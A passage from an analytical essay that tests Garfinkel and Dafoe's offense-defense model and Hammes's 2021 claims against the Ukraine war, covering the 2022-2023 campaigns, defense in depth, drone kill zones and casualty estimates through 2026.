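One answer is that drones have lowered *M*, the number of troops who can usefully gather at one point. The analysis site Re: Russia argues that drones control the lower airspace so thoroughly that neither side can concentrate a significant force without the enemy detecting and attacking it. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that troops who fought in denser groups, such as the North Koreans, took unsustainable casualties.

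The next calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Garfinkel and Dafoe. It keeps their other numbers but halves the maximum concentration, to represent drones that make it more dangerous to mass forces.

| Force on each side | Gets through if 1 unit fits at a point | Gets through if 0.5 fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

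The front now closes at 2.5 units instead of 5. With a required ratio of 2, the defender needs half of the largest force the attacker can bring to one point. If an attacker can gather 600 soldiers, the defender needs 300 there. If drones catch any group larger than 20, 10 defenders are enough, so a thin line can hold.

In the illustration, drones help only the defender, which may overstate the defender's advantage. An attacker's drones also kill defenders in their positions, which lowers the ratio *B* that an attack requires. If drones cut *B* from 2 to 1 while halving *M*, the front closes at 5 units, as it did before drones. The front may also be less thin than it looks, because counting only the soldiers in the trenches understates *D*. Drone crews several kilometers back are also part of the defender's force, and Trench Art describes the infantry's main job as spotting targets for them.

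The calculation is also easier to make now than it would have been in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019), the plain-language version of their argument, distinguishes a new form of force from more of an existing one, a distinction borrowed from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The first dreadnought battleship was a new form of force, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was an increase in quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of greater quantity are easier to forecast, because new forms of force call for new tactics, which armies discover partly by trial and error. Adding soldiers or drones to the formula is a change in quantity, but a drop in *M* changes the formula's terms, which is the kind of change they expected to be hard to foresee.

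### Drone swarms and missiles

For swarms, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a different kind of attack, in which many drones try to get close enough to a target to damage it and the defender sends its own drones to stop them. This was speculative in 2019. The only military swarms they knew to be in development, such as the Pentagon's Perdix drones, were not designed to carry weapons.

They expected growing swarms to help the attacker first, since more drones can concentrate on weakly defended targets and on weak parts of a target. Further growth might then help the defender, if the defender could fill the airspace around the target with its own drones. They thought this plausible but "far from certain." Defending drones may be able to hover in place, coordinate closely and fight several attackers one after another. But if guns or other weapons do most of the defending, this result matters less.

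The 2019 model gives a different result for missile defense. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship, and the ship fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly across the missiles. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Let *P* be 0.5 and *Q* be 0.8, with two interceptors for each missile. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors produce 2 hits, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors produce 20. The defender intercepts the same share in both cases, but a ship that survives 2 hits may not survive 20. Defensive saturation would require a wall of interceptors around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because interceptors packed that closely would interfere with and destroy one another, and a ship can carry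 only a limited number. They therefore expect growth in the number of missiles and interceptors to favor the attacker at every scale.

That conclusion depends on the attacker having a single target. If the attacker spreads ten times as many missiles over ten times as many ships, and the defender also has ten times as many interceptors, each ship still takes 2 hits.

Later simulations support part of the swarm forecast. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates drones defending a valuable unit against an attacking swarm. As the number of defenders grows, the probability of losing the unit falls sharply and reaches essentially zero at a critical number, which varies with the assumptions about weapons and losses. But these results show the effect of adding defenders, whereas the 2019 forecast was about both sides growing together.

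### One round of combat on an even front

All the forces in the general model meet in a single round, so it cannot represent reinforcements, successive waves, or gains that build up over time. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. The war in Ukraine has had thousands of rounds. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia advanced by an average of 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025. That adds up to about 4,800 square kilometers over the year, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, without a breakthrough.

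Losses also accumulate over many rounds. On the front where drones halve the maximum concentration, a defender with 3 units is safe. But if it loses 0.1 more units each month than it replaces, it will have 2.5 left after five months. From then on, an attacker that has kept up its numbers will find gaps.

The invasion model also assumes that no reinforcements arrive during a battle and that the defender cannot anticipate where the attack will come. The first assumption is nearly true for infantry in Ukraine. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes a strip within 15 kilometers of the front where vehicles can hardly move, so soldiers walk 10 to 15 kilometers to their positions. But a drone covers that distance in minutes, and drones also help the defender see an attacker's buildup.

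If both sides have 2 units and only 1 unit fits at a point, 1.2 of the attacker's units would normally get through. But if the defender sees the two threatened points in time and shifts 0.3 units to each, it has 0.5 at both and nothing gets through. This takes less than a third of its force. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for reinforcements leaves their basic mechanism intact. That is true in this example, though reinforcements let the defender stop the whole attack at lower force levels.

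Points on a real front also differ. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that the fighting has centered on rivers, towns and dense forests, where troops have some protection from drones. If two of the ten points have enough cover for the attacker to gather a full unit, and the other eight have enough for only half a unit, the defender needs 3 units instead of 2.5 and must put twice as many troops at each sheltered point as at each of the others.

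Weather matters in a similar way. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that bad weather degrades drone operations in Ukraine. If fog grounds the drones and restores the old maximum concentration, a full unit can get through when both sides have forces of 2.5, although the same forces closed the front on a clear day. A thin line that relies on drones is therefore more fragile than a dense one, but attackers can use the fog only if they are already close enough.

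CEPA also reports that small Russian units slip behind Ukrainian lines and disrupt drone and mortar teams. In the formula, nobody passes a point until the attackers have destroyed every defender there, so such units can get through a front that the formula counts as closed.

Finally, every unit in the formula fights only at its own point. At the other extreme, if the defender's drones could reach the whole front, the defender could meet any attack with its entire force. With a required ratio of 2, the attacker would then need more than twice the defender's total to get anything through. Gap exploitation would disappear, and equal growth would never help the attacker.

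In the battles simulated in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defending drones are also effective only above a critical weapons range. Below that range, the attacking swarm fights as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The exact threshold applies only to that scenario, but a defender whose drones fall below such a threshold would gain more from extending their range than from buying a few more of them.

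## 2022 and 2023: from rapid advances to a fixed front

Twice in 2022 the front in Ukraine moved by tens of kilometers within days, but by the end of 2023 it hardly moved at all.

| Campaign | Dates | Deepest advance | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia toward Kyiv | Feb 24–27, 2022 | about 100 km | over 30 km |
| Russia in Donbas, from Popasna to Lysychansk | May 7–July 3, 2022 | about 30 km | about 500 m |
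| Ukraine at Kherson | Aug 29–Nov 11, 2022 | about 30 km | about 400 m |
| Ukraine at Kharkiv | Sept 6–10, 2022 | about 60 km | about 15 km |
| Ukraine in the south | June 4–Nov 1, 2023 | 17 km | about 110 m |

The distances are rough straight-line measurements, except for the last, which comes from The Economist's *War of attrition* (2023). The Kyiv and Kharkiv rows cover only the fastest days.

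Much of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank that had access to Ukrainian officers and General Staff data. Its accounts are detailed but not neutral. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) ask readers to treat *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* as testimony, because they could not publish much of the material behind it. Two of them had also taken part in Ukraine's wartime decisions.

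### Kyiv and the south

Russia planned to complete its invasion in ten days. Ukraine expected the main attack in Donbas, the eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk, and kept about half its maneuver brigades there. The Russians therefore outnumbered the defenders 12 to 1 north of Kyiv, four times the 3 to 1 advantage attackers are traditionally thought to need, but they failed to take the city.

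Zabrodskyi and colleagues trace the failure largely to secrecy. Most Russian units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion. They set off in road columns, short of fuel, food and ammunition. Some had unloaded weapons and maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many took the same roads and blocked one another. Ukraine raised the level of the small Irpin River by 50 to 70 centimeters, making it a serious obstacle. Russian commanders could not bring enough artillery forward, and around the start of April they withdrew.

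Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit massed fire from two artillery brigades, rather than the anti-tank missiles and Bayraktar TB2s (Turkish armed drones) credited in early videos. *The "Big Three" Revisited* (Henkin 2022) quotes an adviser to Ukraine's top commander as saying that "anti-tank missiles slowed the Russians down, but what killed them was our ..." By mid-September 2022, Russia had lost more than 1,000 tanks, about a third of them abandoned or captured. Only 4 were confirmed Bayraktar kills, although Henkin thinks the true number is higher.

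*Russia learns the perils of aggression in an age of defensive dominance*, a newspaper column from the war's first weeks, called Hammes's 2021 article prescient. But Kyiv is weak evidence for the article's argument. Many of the defenders were not in prepared positions when the invasion began, and the attackers were not ready for a battle. An army that unprepared would probably have done badly in 1973 too.

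In the south, by contrast, Russia took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting. Ukraine's defense plan called for forces on the approach from Crimea, but no major unit was there. Satellites and drones did not stop the advance, because Ukraine had too few troops and guns there to act on what they showed.

### Attrition in Donbas

From April 2022 Russia concentrated on Donbas. For about the first six weeks of the war, the two sides had fired roughly equal amounts of artillery. Then Ukraine began to run out of shells, and by June Russia was firing ten times as much. Russia advanced slowly behind this fire until July.

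Merely holding on did not work well for Ukraine in this battle. Ukraine lost about 30,000 soldiers killed and missing during 2022, according to General Staff data in Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, and most of its losses came in this battle and the later attack on Kherson. Retreating from line to line and counterattacking would have made more military sense, but after the discovery of Russian war crimes near Kyiv, Ukrainian leaders found it unacceptable to abandon towns.

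Russia's offensive stopped when its best units were worn out and Ukraine had begun destroying its ammunition depots with long-range precision weapons. The strikes removed Russia's advantage in firepower and helped Ukraine attack in August and September.

### Kherson and Kharkiv

Ukraine's two offensives in autumn 2022 are the closest thing in this war to a controlled comparison. They began about a week apart and involved the same armies with largely the same weapons, but one advanced more than 30 times as fast as the other.

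Ukraine's government had publicized the Kherson attack in advance, partly to show its allies a success. Russia put some of its best troops there and prepared three defensive lines. Ukrainian units advanced into anti-tank ambushes and artillery fire, gained some ground and slowed as losses mounted. Henkin reports that Russian suicide drones destroyed four guns and two armored carriers of one Ukrainian brigade.

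The assaults did not decide the outcome at Kherson. The Russian troops had the Dnipro River behind them, and Ukraine could hit the crossings that supplied them. Russia withdrew its troops in good order in October and November. Hammes had expected precise long-range fire to stop attackers at chokepoints. At Kherson the chokepoint was behind the defender, so the same kind of fire helped the attacker.

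At Kharkiv, Russia's units were depleted and its reserves had gone south. According to Watling and colleagues, the Russians saw the Ukrainian buildup but had nothing to send against it. Ukrainian teams of tanks and mobile infantry broke through and advanced almost to the border of the Luhansk region, farther than their commanders had expected. This is the gap exploitation that Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled, in which the attacker breaks through a thinly held part of a front that the defender cannot fully cover. It also weakens the idea that surveillance alone makes movement too dangerous, because Russia lacked the troops and guns to respond effectively to what it saw.

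### Russia fills the line

Russia began to mobilize in September 2022, and its withdrawal from Kherson put a wide river in front of its southern flank. According to Watling and colleagues, Russia had about 200,000 troops and 1,350 artillery pieces in Ukraine that autumn, and about 420,000 troops and 2,750 pieces by June 2023. If the front was 1,000 kilometers long on both dates, Russia's average troop density rose from about 200 to 420 soldiers per kilometer.

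Russia gained time for this with a winter offensive that brought heavy losses, above all at Bakhmut, where the Wagner Group, a private military company, did most of the attacking. Wagner lost 19,547 dead and a similar number seriously wounded, against about 10,000 Ukrainians killed or severely wounded. That ratio of about 4 to 1 in Ukraine's favor overstates the defense's advantage, because convicts made up 88 percent of Wagner's losses, while many of the Ukrainians were experienced soldiers who could have strengthened the new brigades then training for the summer. The ratio turned against Ukraine in February, once Russian artillery controlled the roads into the city.

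### How a defense in depth works

Meanwhile Russia built the Surovikin Line, named after the general who ordered it. On the main axis of Ukrainian attack, from Orikhiv toward Tokmak and Melitopol, the line had three belts of positions that together were about 30 kilometers deep.

An attacker first meets mines. They destroy some vehicles, but more importantly they stop the others or force them into a few lanes. To cross quickly, engineers fire a line of explosives over the field, which clears a lane about 6 meters wide, and the vehicles follow in single file. If the first one stops, the next can't pass it or turn around without leaving the lane. Artillery, missile teams hidden in tree lines on the flanks, and helicopters 8 to 10 kilometers away can then fire on the stationary column.

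Deeper minefields make this much worse. Suppose a line charge clears 100 meters and the launching vehicle has an 80 percent chance of surviving each shot. A minefield 120 meters deep, Russia's standard at the start of the summer, takes two shots, and the vehicle has a 64 percent chance of surviving both. A field 500 meters deep, which Russia then aimed for, takes five, and the chance falls to 33 percent.

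Behind the mines, a few soldiers hold the forward trenches. They may fall back when attacked, and artillery that already has the trench's coordinates shells it once the enemy is inside. Tanks and infantry then counterattack before the attackers can bring up fresh troops. All this gives the defending commander time to move reserves. Watling and colleagues estimate that a Ukrainian force that reached Tokmak within a week would have met about 30 percent of the 105,000 Russian troops available in the sector, or roughly 1,000 per kilometer on a 30-kilometer front. A slower attack would have met all of them, or 3,500 per kilometer.

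### Why the 2023 offensive stalled

Ukraine's plan depended on twelve brigades isolating Tokmak in seven days, then pushing on to Melitopol to cut the land route to Crimea. But Western governments had pledged most of the equipment only in January, and much of it arrived late. Many of the soldiers were new recruits with about five weeks of basic training and perhaps a month of training in larger units. The main force had ten mine-clearing vehicles, which overheated after long use.

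The same mechanism operated on the first day at Novodarivka, a village on a neighboring axis. *Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) reconstructs the fighting from participants' accounts, captured documents and video. On June 4 Ukrainian engineers blew two lanes through the narrowest part of the minefield. Armored trucks in the first column got stuck in mud behind the leading tanks, and two Russian tanks knocked out the vehicles one after another. The second column sped up to escape two more tanks, strayed from its lane and lost every vehicle to mines. The Ukrainians lost two companies' worth of vehicles, but some of the infantry reached the village on foot and, with reinforcements, took most of it.

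At nearby Rivnopil the Ukrainians used a different approach. Two tanks and a smoke screen drew the defenders' attention to the front, a group of soldiers opened fire from the east, and then a platoon that had crept up along the western side rushed the trench. Losses were light. But each such attack took days to prepare and gained 700 to 1,200 meters, and the Russians used the pauses to reset their defenses. For the rest of the summer, the Ukrainians had to choose between this slow method and attacks in which they lost too much.

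Artillery was the other main problem. At the start, Ukraine's guns outranged Russia's and forced them back. But Ukraine's guns could not follow the advancing infantry, because the cleared lanes were narrow and Russia was attacking artillery with Lancet loitering munitions. A growing number of Russian guns could then reach the attackers without an effective reply. Ukraine never had more than 55 of its 155-millimeter guns working on the main axis at once, and in some weeks each had only 10 shells per day.

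In July, Ukraine committed the brigades it had saved to exploit a breakthrough. This had some effect, and in one fight 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians out of a position. But Russia rotated fresh regiments into the line, and by mid-September Ukrainian commanders no longer expected to reach Tokmak. In one last operation, Ukrainian troops crossed the Dnipro and won a foothold at Krynky. Commanders did not send a large force over, because they could not have supplied it. Russia had faced the same problem at Kherson.

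Small FPV drones, which pilots steer into a target by camera, were in use but did not stop the offensive. Watling and Reynolds name artillery as the main Russian weapon, followed by anti-tank missiles and helicopters, and Watling and colleagues mention FPV drones mostly as a threat to supply runs. Surveillance drones and Lancet attack drones mattered more. Both armies watched the battlefield from the air almost continuously, so the Russians could see which lanes the Ukrainians used, and Lancets kept the supporting Ukrainian guns away.

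Watling and colleagues also explain why drones helped the defense more that year. Defending troops move less, so their drones, radios and jammers interfere with each other less. Their drones attack troops who are coming toward them, so the drones fly closer to their own control antennas than to the enemy's jammers. Attackers have to move, which exposes them and leaves their decoys behind. This last point is almost the same as Hammes's argument.

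### Was it the defense or the plan?

Watling and colleagues mostly blame poor preparation. They think Ukraine could have broken through to Tokmak if it had managed the planned concentration and speed. Instead, planners hoped that shock would make the Russians run. They believed this had happened at Kharkiv, but the Russians ran there because they had too few troops. Earlier RUSI work had encouraged some optimism. In *Meatgrinder* (May 2023), Watling and Reynolds expected Russian units to lose coordination quickly if Ukraine could disrupt their defenses. But the Russians defended flexibly, mixing fixed positions with maneuver, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Russia also knew roughly when and exactly where the attack would come because of leaked American documents, public statements and intercepted communications, so drones were only part of the reason Ukraine lacked surprise.

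If this is right, the offensive is weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defense than it seems. An attacker with fewer men, fewer guns and half-trained brigades would expect to fail against three prepared defensive lines in almost any modern war. Stephen Biddle similarly interprets these battles in terms of how armies fight.

However, Watling and colleagues also argue that more assault troops on the southern axis would not have added much, because the front was so narrow. By August the Ukrainians were attacking through a corridor 7 kilometers wide between two pieces of high ground. This resembles the limit on useful concentration in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, beyond which extra forces are wasted. A faster advance in the first week might have avoided the narrow corridor, but nobody can now check whether better brigades would have advanced faster.

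Noel Williams, a retired US Marine officer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion during the offensive. His *Military Force Design in an Age of Accelerating Technologic Change* argues that Ukraine erred by attacking in the same way that Russia defended. It contends that swarms of cheap ground robots could have cleared the minefields, since it hardly matters if a robot hits a mine, and that precise munitions could have destroyed the trenches behind them. This is Scharre's idea of sending robots first. Watling and colleagues doubt that such robots were ready, because a hit on a sensor disables them and they often need an operator nearby or connected by cable. Neither army tried this approach on a large scale in 2023, so the question remained unsettled.

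### Zaluzhnyi's essay

On November 1, 2023, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told The Economist that technology had brought the war to a stalemate and that there would most likely be "no deep and beautiful breakthrough." President Zelenskyy rejected the word "stalemate," according to Bielieskov's *Ukraine's Top General Believes Technology Can Defeat Putin's Russia* (2023). Zaluzhnyi's accompanying essay, *Modern Positional Warfare and How to Win in It* (2023), is more careful. It describes a war "gradually moving to a positional form" and discusses how to get out of it. The Institute for the Study of War interpreted the essay the same way, according to Ukrinform's *Zaluzhnyi's essay not about stalemate but how to restore maneuver*.

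Zaluzhnyi finds the cause in parity. Neither side had enough of an advantage in any of five areas to get an attack moving, and he proposes a way out of each:

- *Air.* Russia had more aircraft but kept them at a distance for fear of Ukrainian air defenses. Zaluzhnyi wanted to send masses of cheap decoys and attack drones together to overload Russian air defenses, catch enemy drones with net-carrying hunter drones, and blind night cameras with strobe lights.
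- *Mines.* Russian minefields reached 15 to 20 kilometers deep on important axes. Reconnaissance drones found the clearing teams, and rocket launchers could quickly re-mine a cleared lane. His remedies include laser scanners to find mines, smoke, fuel-air explosives, jet engines from scrapped aircraft and small tunneling robots.
- *Artillery duels.* Western precision shells had worked well until Russian jamming spoiled their GPS guidance. He wanted local GPS signals to restore their accuracy and more kamikaze drones to hunt enemy guns.
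- *Reserves.* Russia could draw on almost three times as many people, and it could strike Ukraine's training grounds. He proposed a single register of people liable for service, wider training and a period of supervised combat experience for recruits.
- *Electronic warfare.* Ukraine had nearly caught up with Russia. It needed more jammers, including some carried by drones during assaults, and better coordination to keep volunteers' equipment from jamming its own side.

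Parity alone cannot explain the fixed front, because two equal armies could also trade large areas of territory. Equality produces a static front only if attacking is harder than defending, so Zaluzhnyi's account depends on a defensive advantage. The minefields he describes provide that advantage, since a rocket launcher can quickly replace mines that engineers spent hours clearing under fire.

A second problem is that Russia could adopt most of these devices too. A new drone or mine scanner would break the deadlock only in the months before Russia copied or countered it, and only if Ukraine had fresh brigades ready to use the opening. *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026), from SCEEUS, a Stockholm research center on Eastern Europe, finds that both sides afterward concentrated on technical measures and paid less attention to their inability to build up reserves.

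### The 2021 claims at the end of 2023

Five of Hammes's eleven claims had met serious evidence on land or in the decision to invade, with mixed results.

The claim about movement (1) held up in the south in 2023 but failed at Kharkiv, where Ukrainian columns advanced 60 kilometers in days. Surveillance was already extensive. According to War on the Rocks, Kyiv knew more about Russian dispositions than Allied commanders learned from broken German codes in the Second World War. But surveillance endangers troops only if the enemy also has weapons that can hit them.

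Claim 3, that commanders would mass fire instead of troops, was partly right. Artillery caused most of the deaths in the main battles, and Ukraine's best results in 2023 came from small groups. But massed troops still worked at Kharkiv.

The central claim, that taking ground requires far more resources than holding it (4), fits Kherson and the 2023 offensive, where defenders were well prepared, but not Kharkiv or Russia's first days in the south, where their lines were thin. These breakthroughs show that the defender's advantage was not automatic, but they do not refute Hammes, who was thinking of defenders in prepared positions.

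Some evidence supported Claim 10, on the electromagnetic spectrum. Defenders could rely on buried cable and messengers, but attackers could not. Ukrainian commanders often held back their jammers during attacks because the jammers also disrupted their own drones.

Early events counted most strongly against the claim that wars of conquest become less likely (11), since Russia invaded four months after the article appeared. But Hammes had said that deterrence works only if leaders recognize the defender's advantage, and Russia's leaders expected little organized resistance. The invasion therefore does not refute the claim, though this condition makes it hard to test.

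Other claims had not yet been fully tested. No defender had launched hundreds of loitering munitions at a brigade-size attack (2), and Ukraine's largest attacks in 2023 involved only a battalion. There was no clear test of the claim about outdated defenders (5), because the defenders who collapsed at Kharkiv were too few rather than outdated. Fighting had begun to test the claims about sea, air, space and cyberattacks (6 to 9), and Ukraine had driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The lasers and microwave weapons that Hammes counted on to protect air bases played no noticeable part.

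## 2024 and 2025: the drone kill zone

After its 2023 counteroffensive failed, Ukraine had to hold more than 1,000 kilometers of front with too few soldiers and shells, while politics in Washington interrupted American aid. Drones were the weapon it could make in large numbers at home. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study from the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Russia also built up its drone fleet, and the two armies created the kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones or artillery are likely to see and hit anything that moves.

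### From sighting to strike

The kill zone depends on constant observation. Reconnaissance drones circle over the front and the roads behind it, receivers pick up radio signals, and microphones listen for approaching drones. Ukrainian units can also intercept video from some Russian drones and see what the Russians are about to attack. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a RUSI paper based on visits to Ukrainian brigades, Watling (2025) considers this constant observation the war's most important change.

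A sighting is useful only if someone with a weapon learns of it quickly. Ukrainian units share sightings on Delta, a digital map of the battlefield that runs on laptops, tablets and phones. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that Delta's AI component helps identify Russian equipment in real time. In summer 2025 the defense minister ordered the whole army to use Delta.

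When one unit marks a vehicle on the map, drone crews in other units can see it too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, describes a module that lets soldiers watch footage from hundreds of drones and identify more than 4,000 targets a day. By June 2026 users were adding over 8 million objects a month to the map and recording more than 6,600 drone hits a day, according to *DELTA records over 6,600 hits on enemy targets daily*, published by the news site Censor.net.

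If a crew has a drone ready, the time from sighting to strike is mostly flight time. Russia's Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, flies at up to 120 kilometers per hour, according to CEPA. At that speed it covers 10 kilometers in five minutes, while a soldier walks about 400 meters. Ukrainian drone operators see far more targets than they can hit, as Watling observed, so the number of drones and trained pilots limits the killing more than finding targets does.

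Both armies use drones heavily against supply lines. Soldiers in a covered dugout are hard to hit, but they need food, water, ammunition and eventually replacements, and people have to cross open ground to bring these. Ukrainian bomber drones drop mines on the roads, and FPV drones attack anyone who continues on foot. Watling notes that the attacks can work even if some traffic gets through, as long as each relief of the troops loses as many soldiers as it brings in.

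Losses depend heavily on the depth of the zone. Suppose, as an illustration, that drones hit 2 percent of soldiers for each kilometer they walk. About 11 percent would then be hit going in and back through a zone 3 kilometers deep, and about 38 percent through one 12 kilometers deep, not counting losses in fighting at the front.

Armies therefore send machines where they can. Ukrainian bomber drones carry up to 10 kilograms of supplies at a time, and ground robots haul heavier loads and bring out the wounded. By November 2025, ground robots had delivered nearly 300 tons to Ukrainian units in the kill zone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025). Russian drones also attack the robots, and sometimes nobody can evacuate the wounded.

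### How far the zone spread

*The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) gives a rare measurement of how the ground that neither side controlled deepened at a single place. Édouard Maurin, a French volunteer, fought near Kotlyne, just west of Pokrovsk, in January 2025, when that ground was 1 to 2 kilometers deep. By September 2026 it was five to eight times deeper.

Other estimates are larger, partly because they measure different things. In August 2025 Ukrainian officers told Watling that the contested zone was usually 15 kilometers across, and that weapons up to 30 kilometers beyond its edge could affect the fighting inside it. The Institute for the Study of War, which measures outward from the front line, put the kill zone at 20 kilometers in November 2025 and at 15 to 25 kilometers in June 2026 (*Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized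 Attacks*). CSIS gave 20 to 40 kilometers in July 2026, and Myre gave 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometers) that October. The zone grew a lot in 2025, but these figures don't show whether it kept growing at the same rate afterward.

The kill zone is deadliest near the front. According to Watling, most FPV kills in 2025 occurred within 3 kilometers on either side of the forward Ukrainian positions. Farther out, the drones mostly threaten vehicles and supply lines.

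The zone grew because drones flew farther. One of Molloy's interviewees said that fitting commercial quadcopters with better antennas and signal boosters raised their range from 3 kilometers to 15. Russia began using larger drones to carry small ones forward, as well as drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. By July 2025, Russian drones were hitting vehicles on a highway northwest of Pokrovsk that was, in parts, 40 to 50 kilometers from the fighting.

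### How many casualties drones cause

Artillery was the main killer in 2022 and 2023. For the period from 2024 to mid-2026, Molloy cites assessments that small drones inflict about 80 percent of casualties and account for 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. These figures cover the whole period, so they don't show changes within it. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (April 2026), former Ukrainian defense minister Zagorodnyuk credited drone units with over 80 percent of enemy casualties, although they make up only 20 percent of personnel. CSIS reported in July 2026 that some estimates attributed more than 90 percent of Russian casualties to drones.

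Ukraine's count of hits that soldiers report and verify through Delta allows a rough check on drones' share of Russian casualties. In the first two months after the whole army adopted the system in 2025, it verified over 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets, a quarter of them people, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian DELTA verified over 130 thousand destroyed and damaged targets*. That is about 16,000 Russian soldiers a month, while CSIS estimates nearly 35,000 Russian casualties a month for 2025. Even if drones had caused every verified hit, they would account for less than half of those casualties. However, the count misses hits without usable video, and many units had only just started reporting.

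The 2026 count comes much closer to the usual estimates. Around the beginning of August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs* that drones had killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russians since January. Over seven months, that is about 27,600 a month, or 81 to 92 percent of the 30,000 to 34,000 monthly casualties that CSIS estimates. But CSIS relies partly on Ukrainian officials, so the two figures are not independent. The jump from the previous autumn probably reflects both fuller reporting and more casualties.

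Counting from video also favors drones, because a drone films its own hit and a mine or shell usually does not. If a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then kills the crew, the drone gets the credit. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drone strikes had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, because crews recovered and repaired many of the guns. Drones can also account for a high share of losses because other weapons are scarce. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments said that the army used FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacked alternatives.

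### Slower than the Somme?

The best-known figures for these two years are in CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026), which compares Russian offensives with earlier ones, including the Allied attack on the Somme in the First World War. The table adds figures from an earlier CSIS brief for Ukraine's 2024 attack into Russia's Kursk region.

| Offensive | Dates | Advance | Average per day |
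|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Chasiv Yar | Feb 2024–Jan 2026 | about 10 km | 15 m |
| Russia, Kupiansk | Nov 2024–Jan 2026 | 9.5 km | 23 m |
| Russia, Pokrovsk | Feb 2024–Jan 2026 | just under 50 km | 70 m |
| France and Britain, Somme | July–Nov 1916 | about 11 km | 80 m |
| Russia, Huliaipole | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18.5 km | 297 m |
| Ukraine, Kursk | Aug 2024 | about 30 km | 1,250 m |

Russia took about 3,604 square kilometers of Ukraine in 2024, or 0.6 percent of the country, and 4,831 in 2025, or 0.8 percent. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered roughly 415,000 casualties in 2025, or about 86 for each square kilometer of Ukraine it gained. Ukraine suffered 500,000 to 600,000 casualties from the start of the invasion to the end of 2025.

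The daily rates of advance depend heavily on which endpoints are used. In June 2025, CSIS (2025) put Russia's advance in Donetsk at 135 meters a day, almost twice the rate in the January 2026 brief. The June brief measured about 60 kilometers from Avdiivka toward Pokrovsk between February 2024 and April 2025. The January brief covers almost nine more months but measures just under 50 kilometers. Russia had not lost 10 kilometers in between, so the two briefs probably measured to different points on the front.

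If Russia had covered 60 kilometers by January 2026, its average would be about 88 meters a day, slightly faster than the Allies on the Somme in 1916. The Institute for the Study of War measures an advance of 39 kilometers from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk in 21 months, or about 61 meters a day. All three rates are very slow for an offensive, but only two are slower than the Somme.

For its 2025 brief, CSIS says it picked a variety of offensives that lasted more than one day and in which the attacker advanced without air superiority or substantial surprise. Leaving out attackers who gained nothing makes past offensives look faster than they typically were. The rule also seems to exclude Kursk, which CSIS uses as an example of the benefits of surprise. These battles can show that Russia's advance was slow, but not that it was among the slowest in a century.

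The Pokrovsk average also covers several campaigns. Russia attacked the city head-on in the spring of 2024, switched to surrounding it that autumn, and did not prioritize the sector again until the spring and summer of 2025. Advances of similar speed can also involve very different losses. The Allies lost roughly 600,000 men on the Somme in under five months, more than Russia lost along the whole Ukrainian front in 2025.

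### How attackers adapted

Massed attacks failed for much the same reasons as in 2023, but drones made each problem worse. Ukrainian units could see a column assembling and lay mines on its expected route before it set out. Drones attacked the mine-clearing vehicles first, which stranded the others. Drone crews in neighboring sectors could join in without moving, so an attacker who concentrated troops against one weak point came under fire from several sectors. In early April 2025 an explosion disabled the lead vehicle of a Russian column near Andriivka, in Donetsk, and blocked the road. Ukrainian drones and artillery then destroyed or damaged about 12 armored vehicles and tanks.

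By late 2024 Russia had largely stopped such attacks. In the first 24 days of August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the front, according to Watling. It had found 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Russian assault troops tried motorcycles, buggies and golf carts instead, hoping to cross the zone before the drones arrived. This worked until Ukraine improved its reconnaissance and strike drones.

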